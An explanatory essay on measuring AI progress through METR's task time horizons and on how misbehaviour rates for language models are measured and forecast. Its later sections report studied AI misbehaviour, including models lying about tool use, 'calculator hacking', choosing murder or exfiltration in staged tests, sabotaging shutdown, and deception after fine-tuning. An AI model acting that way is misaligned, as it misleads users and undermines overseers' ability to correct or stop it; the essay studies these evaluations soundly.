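Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needed 30 minutes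 and another two hours, the task counts as one hour.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve for each model, which in base-2 logarithms is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and an s of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task.

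Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, an increase of nearly 12 doublings. The line through 12 leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust this slope more than any single horizon. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, which would raise the line without changing its slope much.

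The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5's estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the set.

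### Where minutes mislead

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty partly from which models solved it, and fitted a flexible curve linking difficulty to human time. The curve climbs over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a typical 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

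Their curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than their baseline, a variant of METR's method, by all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same trend when they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore works well as a chart of ability, even where its labels in minutes are inexact.

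The finding matters more for forecasts, because METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours and nobody has measured how difficulty rises with task length beyond that. The time horizon could stall if difficulty rises steeply, even with models improving as fast as before, or it could grow quickly without any breakthrough if difficulty hardly rises.

### What the date stands in for

Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. Kwa and colleagues found much the same trend when they used estimated training dates instead of release dates.

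Both dates work as predictors because they correlate with factors that do change a model. Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. Over the same years, researchers found algorithms that need less compute for the same performance. More recently, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. These factors all increased over time, so the chart can't show how much each contributed.

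Kwa and colleagues say that greater reliability and better reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes seem to be driving the trend. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 runs they read, the model repeated actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Such improvements help explain how newer models complete longer tasks. But developers can make models more reliable only by changing their training, so a forecaster still needs to know which changes worked and whether developers can keep making them.

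### A model in which compute drives the trend

The compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues is an attempt to replace the date with its causes. It uses these quantities:

- Y is the 50% time horizon.
- C is the compute used to train a model.
- E is the compute used for experiments on algorithms.
- A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C.

Two equations connect them:

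Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt = k·A^(1−φ)·E^λ

In the first equation, some function F converts training compute, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, into a horizon. The second equation, borrowed from the economics of research, describes how fast algorithms improve. More experiments speed up this improvement by an amount that depends on λ, while φ (β in the original notation) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

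Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, k·E^λ/A^φ. If experiments grow quickly, the top of this fraction rises and algorithms improve faster. That raises A, and with it the bottom of the fraction. The growth rate settles down when top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when

growth of A = (λ/φ) × growth of E

Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The first equation then implies

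growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

If developers always split their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the rate of the total. Combining the two results gives

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of total compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and total compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if ε was also constant, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, the horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to compute's.

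Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/φ from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, if a company trained a model with ten times the compute using today's algorithms, the horizon would be about 2.8 times as long. If it also ran ten times as many experiments and waited for better algorithms, the horizon would be about 7.7 times its original length.

In OpenAI's spending projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly, so later milestones are delayed more. A one-week horizon would arrive about two years late, and a one-month horizon four years late. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon would arrive seven years late.

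### One history, several causal models

Other causal models fit the same growth rates but give different forecasts. Suppose that compute has been doubling twice a year, that the number of researchers has been growing 1.6-fold a year (0.68 doublings), and that the horizon has been doubling every 196 days (1.86 times a year). Let each doubling of compute add *a* doublings to the horizon, counting its effects through better algorithms, and let each doubling of research staff add *b*. Then

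2a + 0.68b = 1.86

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. All three rows below fit the past perfectly, but they differ on what happens if compute starts to double only once a year:

| What lengthens the horizon | a | b | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0.93 | 0 | 392 days |
| Both, half each | 0.465 | 1.37 | 261 days |
| Researchers alone | 0 | 2.74 | 196 days |

To choose between them, a forecaster would need a period when compute and staff grew at different rates, or an experiment that changed one without the other.

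The comparison of Llama and Qwen models comes closest to such an experiment. It counts against the bottom row, because the horizon lengthened with compute while the algorithms stayed nearly the same. The top two rows are harder to separate. An *a* of 0.465 is almost the same as the estimated ε of 0.454, so the middle row is roughly what would follow if better algorithms came only from researchers and not from experiments that use compute. Whitfill and colleagues' rough estimate of *b*, only about 0.29, counts against that row. With that estimate, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45%, close to the 50% in their main model. But the estimate depends on a particular formula for how staff and compute combine, which the Llama and Qwen models can't test.

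The comparison also has a flaw, which Whitfill and colleagues partly corrected. Horizons levelled off for the largest models, and one likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little text for its size. They used Hoffmann's loss formula to calculate how much compute would have reached the same loss with the best split between model size and training text. This adjustment raised the variation explained by a single slope from 90.6% to 94.9%.

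A curve with diminishing returns fitted even better, at 97.2%. If that curve is right, ε falls as models grow, and a compute slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that a constant ε would not distinguish their model from others, since other models could imply one too.

### Faster growth since 2024

The model starts from a constant rate of growth, but recent growth has been faster. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and gave these doubling times:

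| Models released from | Original 170 tasks | New 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the three earliest models, so the 196-day doubling time in the last column is based on their old horizons. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

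If compute alone sets the pace, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, its growth rate must have more than doubled in 2024 to produce this change. But their estimates of OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth rate stayed roughly constant. So either something other than compute changed, or the measurement did.

Some of the change comes from how horizons are measured. The post-2023 doubling time fell by a fifth between the table's two columns, mainly because METR changed the tasks. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This is a composition effect, and METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new tasks can't explain all of the change, because growth also looks faster after 2024 with the original tasks.

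In his essay *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, one of the three researchers behind the compute model, doubts the common view that reinforcement learning is responsible. He suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble those on which developers train their models, since both need answers that a computer can check easily. If so, the progress is real but narrower than it looks. He also thinks that the harder tasks may favour AI models, for instance by letting them consult the scoring program repeatedly, and that with about 20 data points, luck could still play a part.

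If reinforcement learning is responsible, the fast growth may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Suppose a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%. The compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double, and after that the compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. Kwa and colleagues also say reinforcement learning may have given a one-time boost, though they think it more likely to raise the growth rate.

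Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling rate continues. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. At 89 days per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in January 2027, and at 196 days, in February 2028. An error in one model's horizon matters much less, because halving the horizon delays the date by only one doubling time.

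A careful forecaster has already underestimated progress by relying on the slower rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that a METR employee made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the employee's forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative.

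Kwa and colleagues had warned of this kind of risk in March 2025. They randomly altered their data 10,000 times to see how much their forecast would move, and got an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029, for the arrival of a one-month horizon. They said the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which together account for most of their uncertainty. The narrow interval shows how well the data fix the line through past models, but the forecast could still be wrong if whatever produced that line changes.

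### Extending a line without knowing its causes

Becker nevertheless defends extrapolation, mainly from experience. He says that most people who now trust straight lines began as sceptics, made their own guesses about AI progress, and found that the lines predicted better. He also thinks that skills at very different levels tend to improve at a similar rate, and cites METR's finding that horizons grow at similar rates in quite different kinds of work. He admits that the essay offers little direct evidence. He has also become less confident that his own compute model will matter in time, because he now thinks models may reach remarkable milestones before any compute slowdown takes effect.

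In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander agrees that a forecaster who understands the process behind a trend should use that knowledge. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the process should fall back on Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the rule predicts another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

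The 22% comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a trend will last L years in total and that we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its life. After t years, the fraction of its life that has passed, t/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than s further years if L is greater than t + s, which is the same as t/L being less than t/(t + s). So

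P(more than s further years) = t / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, and the chance of an earlier end is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

Setting s equal to t gives 50%, so seven further years is the median. Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but the mean under this formula is infinite, because the chance of a very long continuation shrinks too slowly. Under a similar distribution with a mean of seven further years, the trend would have a (7/9)² chance of lasting two more years, or about 60%, and about a 40% chance of ending sooner.

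The choice of starting date matters even more, because Alexander's rule concerns the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's data suggest growth may have sped up in 2024.

| Trend begins | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (his date for GPT-1) | 9 years | 18% | 9 years |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |

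So the rule gives little support for extrapolating the fast growth since 2024 many years ahead. It also doesn't indicate whether the change will be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

Forecasters also have some relevant knowledge, such as roughly how long a data centre takes to build and how much money companies plan to spend. Lindy's law is most useful for challenging someone who says a trend is about to end and whose only reason is that all trends end eventually.

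### The sigmoid of February 2026

Alexander's main target is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. A sigmoid grows fastest at its *inflection point*, where it has reached half its final height. They estimated that this point was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing.

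They didn't present the curve as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Still, the curve implied a ceiling that could be tested. METR's data at the time put the horizon at 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. If those models were about halfway up the curve, the ceiling was around three and a half hours.

In December 2025, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, or nearly five hours, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. In February 2026, it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than three times the implied ceiling. Differences in method are too small to explain that gap. For example, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task lengths at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

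The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models almost all the weight. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds 289 to the sum of squared errors, while making GPT-2's horizon ten times too long adds only 0.09. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the second error counts far more than the first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

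METR has a more basic objection to any such fit. The early part of a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential, so data from that part can't show where the ceiling is. In the standard formula, the proportional growth rate at horizon h is its initial value times 1 − h/K, where K is the ceiling. At a horizon of two hours, growth has slowed by 2% if the ceiling is 100 hours and by 0.02% if it is 10,000 hours. METR's horizon estimates are too uncertain for anyone to detect that difference. In January 2026, for example, its interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes.

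For the same reason, the failed forecast rules out a ceiling of a few hours but not one of several hundred hours, which would have produced nearly the same chart. Alexander cites other premature predictions of a slowdown, such as United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off and official forecasts that solar power's growth would slow. He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often predicted slowdowns arrive on time. The airspeed record, another of his examples, did stop rising, at about 3,500 km/h, after three or four generations of engines.

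### When the process changes

In the second half of their paper, Ge and colleagues propose a cause for the growth in ability. In their account, larger models and more data produced the growth before 2023, and when that became too expensive, training models to reason step by step sustained it. They treat ability as a product of the two technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid.

In a simplified version, ability is the product of several sigmoids, one for each technology, that take off at different times. Its growth rate falls a little each time a technology passes its inflection point, so growth slows if the list of technologies is fixed, and the line stays straight only if researchers keep adding new ones. In the paper's fit, the ability of base models passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. We can't tell from METR's chart whether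 reasoning did, because the chart's last point, Claude Mythos Preview, is from May 2026, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had stated the general principle in *The Weak Inside View* (2008). His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some forecasters extended this trend to a time when machines would be far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky replied that the pace of doubling presumably depends on how fast human engineers think, so nobody should expect the same pace once machines do the engineering. He thought causal reasoning could show that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

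Becker's and Yudkowsky's positions conflict less than they seem to. Extrapolating a straight line can beat most people's guesses year after year, as long as the same kinds of companies keep spending growing sums on the same kinds of research. That record is little evidence of what happens when one of those conditions changes.

Kwa and colleagues expect the trend to speed up mainly because of the change that Yudkowsky described. The main inputs to AI research are compute and researchers' labor, and AI systems may come to supply much of the labor. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 was close to that in February 2026. Longer horizons would then raise the horizon's growth rate, because models that can handle longer tasks would speed up the research that produces their successors. The horizon would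 grow faster than exponentially for as long as this feedback lasted.

Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility in their main model, where only compute improves algorithms. Their version that includes researchers' labour can be used to estimate the effect roughly. On their figures, each doubling of research labour eventually adds about 0.29 doublings to the horizon. If AI systems made effective labour grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, with compute growing as before, the horizon's doubling time would fall from 196 days to about 139. The change is modest because, in this version, each further increase in labour adds less unless compute grows too. If labour could fully replace experiments, the effect would be much larger.

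A release-date chart can't show which is right, but a company could learn a lot by giving two similar research teams the same compute, letting only one of them use AI assistants, and comparing how much each team improved the training algorithms.

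## What a misbehaviour rate measures and what it predicts

A misbehaviour rate depends on which conversations a developer samples, just as METR's time horizons depend on which tasks are in the set. It also depends on the grader. The rate can therefore change while the model stays the same, and anyone who wants to predict or prevent harm needs to know why it changed.

### A weighted sum

Suppose a developer sorts a model's responses into contexts, such as ordinary chat and *agentic* use, in which the model carries out a task by itself with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The misbehaviour rate is then

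r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

- w_k is the share of responses that belong to context k. The shares add up to 1.
- p_k is the probability that the grader marks a response in context k as misbehaviour. It depends on the model, on the tools and instructions it works with, and on the grader.

In this invented example, a company replaces an old model with a new one that misbehaves a fifth less often in both contexts:

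| Model | Rate in chat | Rate in agentic use | Overall, 95% chat and 5% agentic | Overall, 80% chat and 20% agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10% | 5.0% | 0.345% | 1.08% |
| New | 0.08% | 4.0% | 0.276% | 0.864% |

When chat makes up 95% of use and agentic tasks the other 5%, the old model's misbehaviour rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%. If agentic use grows to 20%, the rate roughly triples to 1.08% even though the model is unchanged, which is called a composition effect. If the company also switches to the new model during the same months, the published rate goes from 0.345% to 0.864%. A newspaper could then report that the new model misbehaves two and a half times as often as the old one, although it misbehaves less often in both chat and agentic use.

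How the rise of 0.519 percentage points divides between the mix and the model depends on which we change first. If we change the mix first, the mix adds 0.735 points and the new model takes away 0.216. If we change the model first, it takes away only 0.069 points and the mix adds 0.588. The results differ because the new model's improvement matters more when agentic use is common. A company deciding whether to keep the new model should compare the old model's 1.08% with the new model's 0.864%, both under the current mix, since its users have already changed what they do.

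Each context is itself a mixture. Chat includes recipes, homework and medical questions, and a model may handle these very differently. An analyst can keep dividing until each context is a single conversation, with all its earlier messages. The only remaining randomness then comes from the model's sampling of tokens and from what its tools return.

### The grader and the threshold

Graders make mistakes in both directions. Let s be the share of real misbehaviour that a grader catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

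m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

False alarms distort the measured rate most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, and a grader catches 90% of real cases but also wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 harmless responses. The measured rate is then 29 per 100,000, and about two-thirds of the flagged responses are false alarms. If retraining halves the true rate, the measured rate falls by only 16%, to 24.5 per 100,000.

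Many graders give each answer a score, and researchers choose the threshold at which it counts as misbehaviour. This is common in work on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Typically a grader scores each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different graders and rules, including rules on whether an answer exactly at the threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

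Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, call such thresholds "design choices rather than properties of the phenomenon". They built a benchmark for emergent misalignment and used it on eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. They tried 15 pairs of thresholds, one for whether an answer is coherent enough to count and one for whether it is misaligned. The ranking of the models barely changed. Its correlation with the standard ranking averaged 0.984, where 1 means an identical order, and only neighbours with similar scores swapped places. The scores typically varied by 3% to 12%.

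That is far less than the range Gupta and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Domingues and colleagues average over all the scores the grader might have given, weighted by probability, whereas the widest range in Gupta and colleagues' study came from drawing a single score each time.

A stable ranking requires the grader to make similar errors on every model. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested how often differently trained versions of a model chose murder or exfiltration (sending data out without permission) in staged scenarios. An earlier grader had marked about twice as many murders as it should have, and the excess differed between versions. The testing session also affected the results. In one comparison, two versions seemed to differ by 8.3 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 0.2 points when they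 were measured together. De la Fuente and Conmy now test compared versions in one session where they can. Where they can't, they retest the original model in each session, and its rate has varied between about 40% and 46%.

A misbehaviour rate also depends on which responses researchers choose to include in the denominator. For some behaviours, such as stating falsehoods, Domingues and colleagues exclude refusals. Suppose a model gives 10 false answers and 90 true ones, a rate of 10%. If it then starts refusing 50 of the questions it used to answer correctly, the rate rises to 10 out of 50, or 20%, though users see no more falsehoods than before.

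### Equal rates, different behaviour

A single rate can also hide which behaviour has changed. Most studies of emergent misalignment rely on a few broad questions, often the same eight. Domingues and colleagues compared the rate on those eight questions with separate tests of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They scored each change from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible result).

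The broad rate tracked the average change in behaviour well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but poorly indicated which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical broad rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code and on faulty mathematics both gave a broad rate of 0.00, averaged over the eight models, but the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the faulty mathematics raised deception by 0.31. A firm that uses a model to screen job applicants would want to know about the rise in discrimination, whatever the broad rate is.

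### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Safety tests often use prompts that someone has chosen because they are difficult, so the mix of contexts is nothing like the mix in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tries to get the mix right by reusing real conversations:

1. Sample recent conversations with an existing model Y at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
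2. Have the unreleased model X write the next response to each prefix.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of marked responses as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare.

In the notation X → Y, model X responds to prefixes from the deployment of model Y. The shares w_k come from the prefixes, and the probabilities p_k come from the new model. The forecast should be good if the new model's users ask for much the same things as the old model's users did.

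The study looks at 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to have their data used this way. The rates therefore cover only part of people's use of these models.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. *Challenging Prompts* is a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI reports the results in its *system cards*, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The other baseline assumes that every rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 responses:

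| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use ("no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been much closer. The forecast implied roughly 12 cases in a sample of about 700,000 conversations, but there were nearly 250, so chance can't explain the error. For lying about tools, however, the simulation predicted a threefold rise that the "no change" forecast missed.

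### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would go up or down. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and that Challenging Prompts also covered, the simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The test had found none in any of the models, so it predicted no change. In those cases it was too insensitive rather than misleading. Across all 27 comparable changes, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

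The simulation did not predict better than assuming no change. Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed a scoring rule based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no significant evidence that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). Fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened its average the most.

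Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must do badly in categories selected because they changed, and nobody can make that selection before the release. A safety team could still use the simulation to warn of large changes, if the team accepts that some warnings will be false.

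The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April, after the release, with forecasts from an improved simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then. The original forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline, while the April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made this baseline look weaker than it was. The correction reduced the simulation's advantage (p = 0.047), and they do not present the corrected result as confirmation.

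OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. An estimate that accurate is useful for a behaviour that occurs 50 times in 100,000 responses. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Changing the prefixes and keeping the model

A forecast can be wrong because users changed what they asked for or because the simulation differed from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with two comparisons:

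| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.2 against 5.4 → 5.4 | Model, simulated tools, grader | Prefixes |
| 5.4 → 5.4 against GPT-5.4 in real use | Model, deployment that supplies the prefixes, grader | Simulated or real environment |

The comparison in the top row is causal. GPT-5.4 responds to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment and to prefixes from its own, while everything else that could affect the rate stays the same, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the prefixes. Comparing the two models' rates in real use would not show this, because the model, the users and the season all changed. The same design can isolate the effect of the model by comparing 5.2 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.2, which keeps the prefixes the same and changes the model.

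The prefixes mattered less than the environment. If the simulation had matched the real product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking therefore seems to come from differences between the simulation and the product, which is plausible because the behaviour consists of misusing a browser. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how responses were sampled, which they have since fixed.

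A prefix, however, contains both the user's requests and the older model's earlier replies, so the comparison measures their joint effect. It also covers only the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, two products that people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a model that offers something quite new.

Rates also appear to vary a good deal without a new model. For the median category, the rate varied more within the lifetime of one model than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during the same weeks, so we can't attribute all of this variation to a changing mix of conversations. Even so, a company comparing one week of the old model with one week of the new one could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the release.

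### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final response to each, and compared the misbehaviour rates in these responses with those in real use.

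The WildChat rates correlated with the real ones at 0.65, over behaviours ranging from very rare to fairly common. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the old conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original chats had never done it. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

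Agreement was much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic use, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors for these about 37 times those for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they report over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, though a few extreme cases may explain the discrepancy. The weighted sum would still lead us to expect larger errors for these six. WildChat contains very little agentic work, so it gives almost no weight to the contexts in which these failures mostly happen, and adjusting the grader cannot make up for missing contexts.

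### Two tests that rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model responded to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long, invented conversations to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two tests ranked these eleven models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973, and disagreed on the order of only two of the 55 pairs.

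This is odd, because the tests have so little in common. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them:

- Ordinary conversations may carry a broad signal of how safe a model is, and this signal may extend to the serious cases that Petri targets.
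- Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. The agreement would then reveal little about serious misbehaviour.

Release date may also contribute. If companies have steadily improved both everyday reliability and behaviour under pressure, newer models will rank higher on both tests even if neither improvement helps the other. A general factor across benchmarks can arise in the same way. Researchers could investigate this by training a model only to make fewer everyday mistakes, then checking whether its Petri score improves on the scenarios about deception and oversight.

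The judge is another weak point because it is an OpenAI model and may favour other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking. But o3 could have the same bias, so a judge from another developer would be a better check.

### Rates, dispositions and the next failure

A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*. The share of a café's glasses that break each month depends on how fragile they are and how often the staff drop them, but it does not itself cause any glass to break. The manager can lower the share by buying thicker glasses or laying a carpet.

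A misbehaviour rate also describes behaviour without causing it, just as a murder rate does not cause murders. The p_k describe the model's dispositions, that is, how likely it is to misbehave in each context, as judged by a given grader, and the w_k describe how often each context comes up. When a model helps someone commit fraud, the causes are the request, the earlier messages, the tools and the model's parameters, not the 1.2% rate.

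A lower misbehaviour rate doesn't on its own show that a developer prevented failures, for instance by retraining the model, taking away a tool or blocking certain requests. The developer may only have made the test easier.

Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence supports a claim of the form "in setting S, with evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p". Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects, such as misleading real people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations. They think the language of causes and motives appears in many papers that only report a rate.

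In research on shutdown, some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down even when the instructions told them to allow it, and researchers described this as self-preservation. Later work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Both explanations fit the same rate of sabotage, but they attribute different dispositions to the model and differ on what would help. Clearer instructions should stop a model that is trying to finish its task, but not one that is trying to avoid being shut down.

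### When a rate measures something training can change

A defender of the causal reading can argue that the rate matters to causation because it measures a disposition that developers can change, as engineers can change the temperature of a gas. If the prompts, tools and grader stay fixed, a lower rate means that the model has become less likely to misbehave in those contexts, unless the drop is due to chance. The model should then misbehave less often when users make similar requests.

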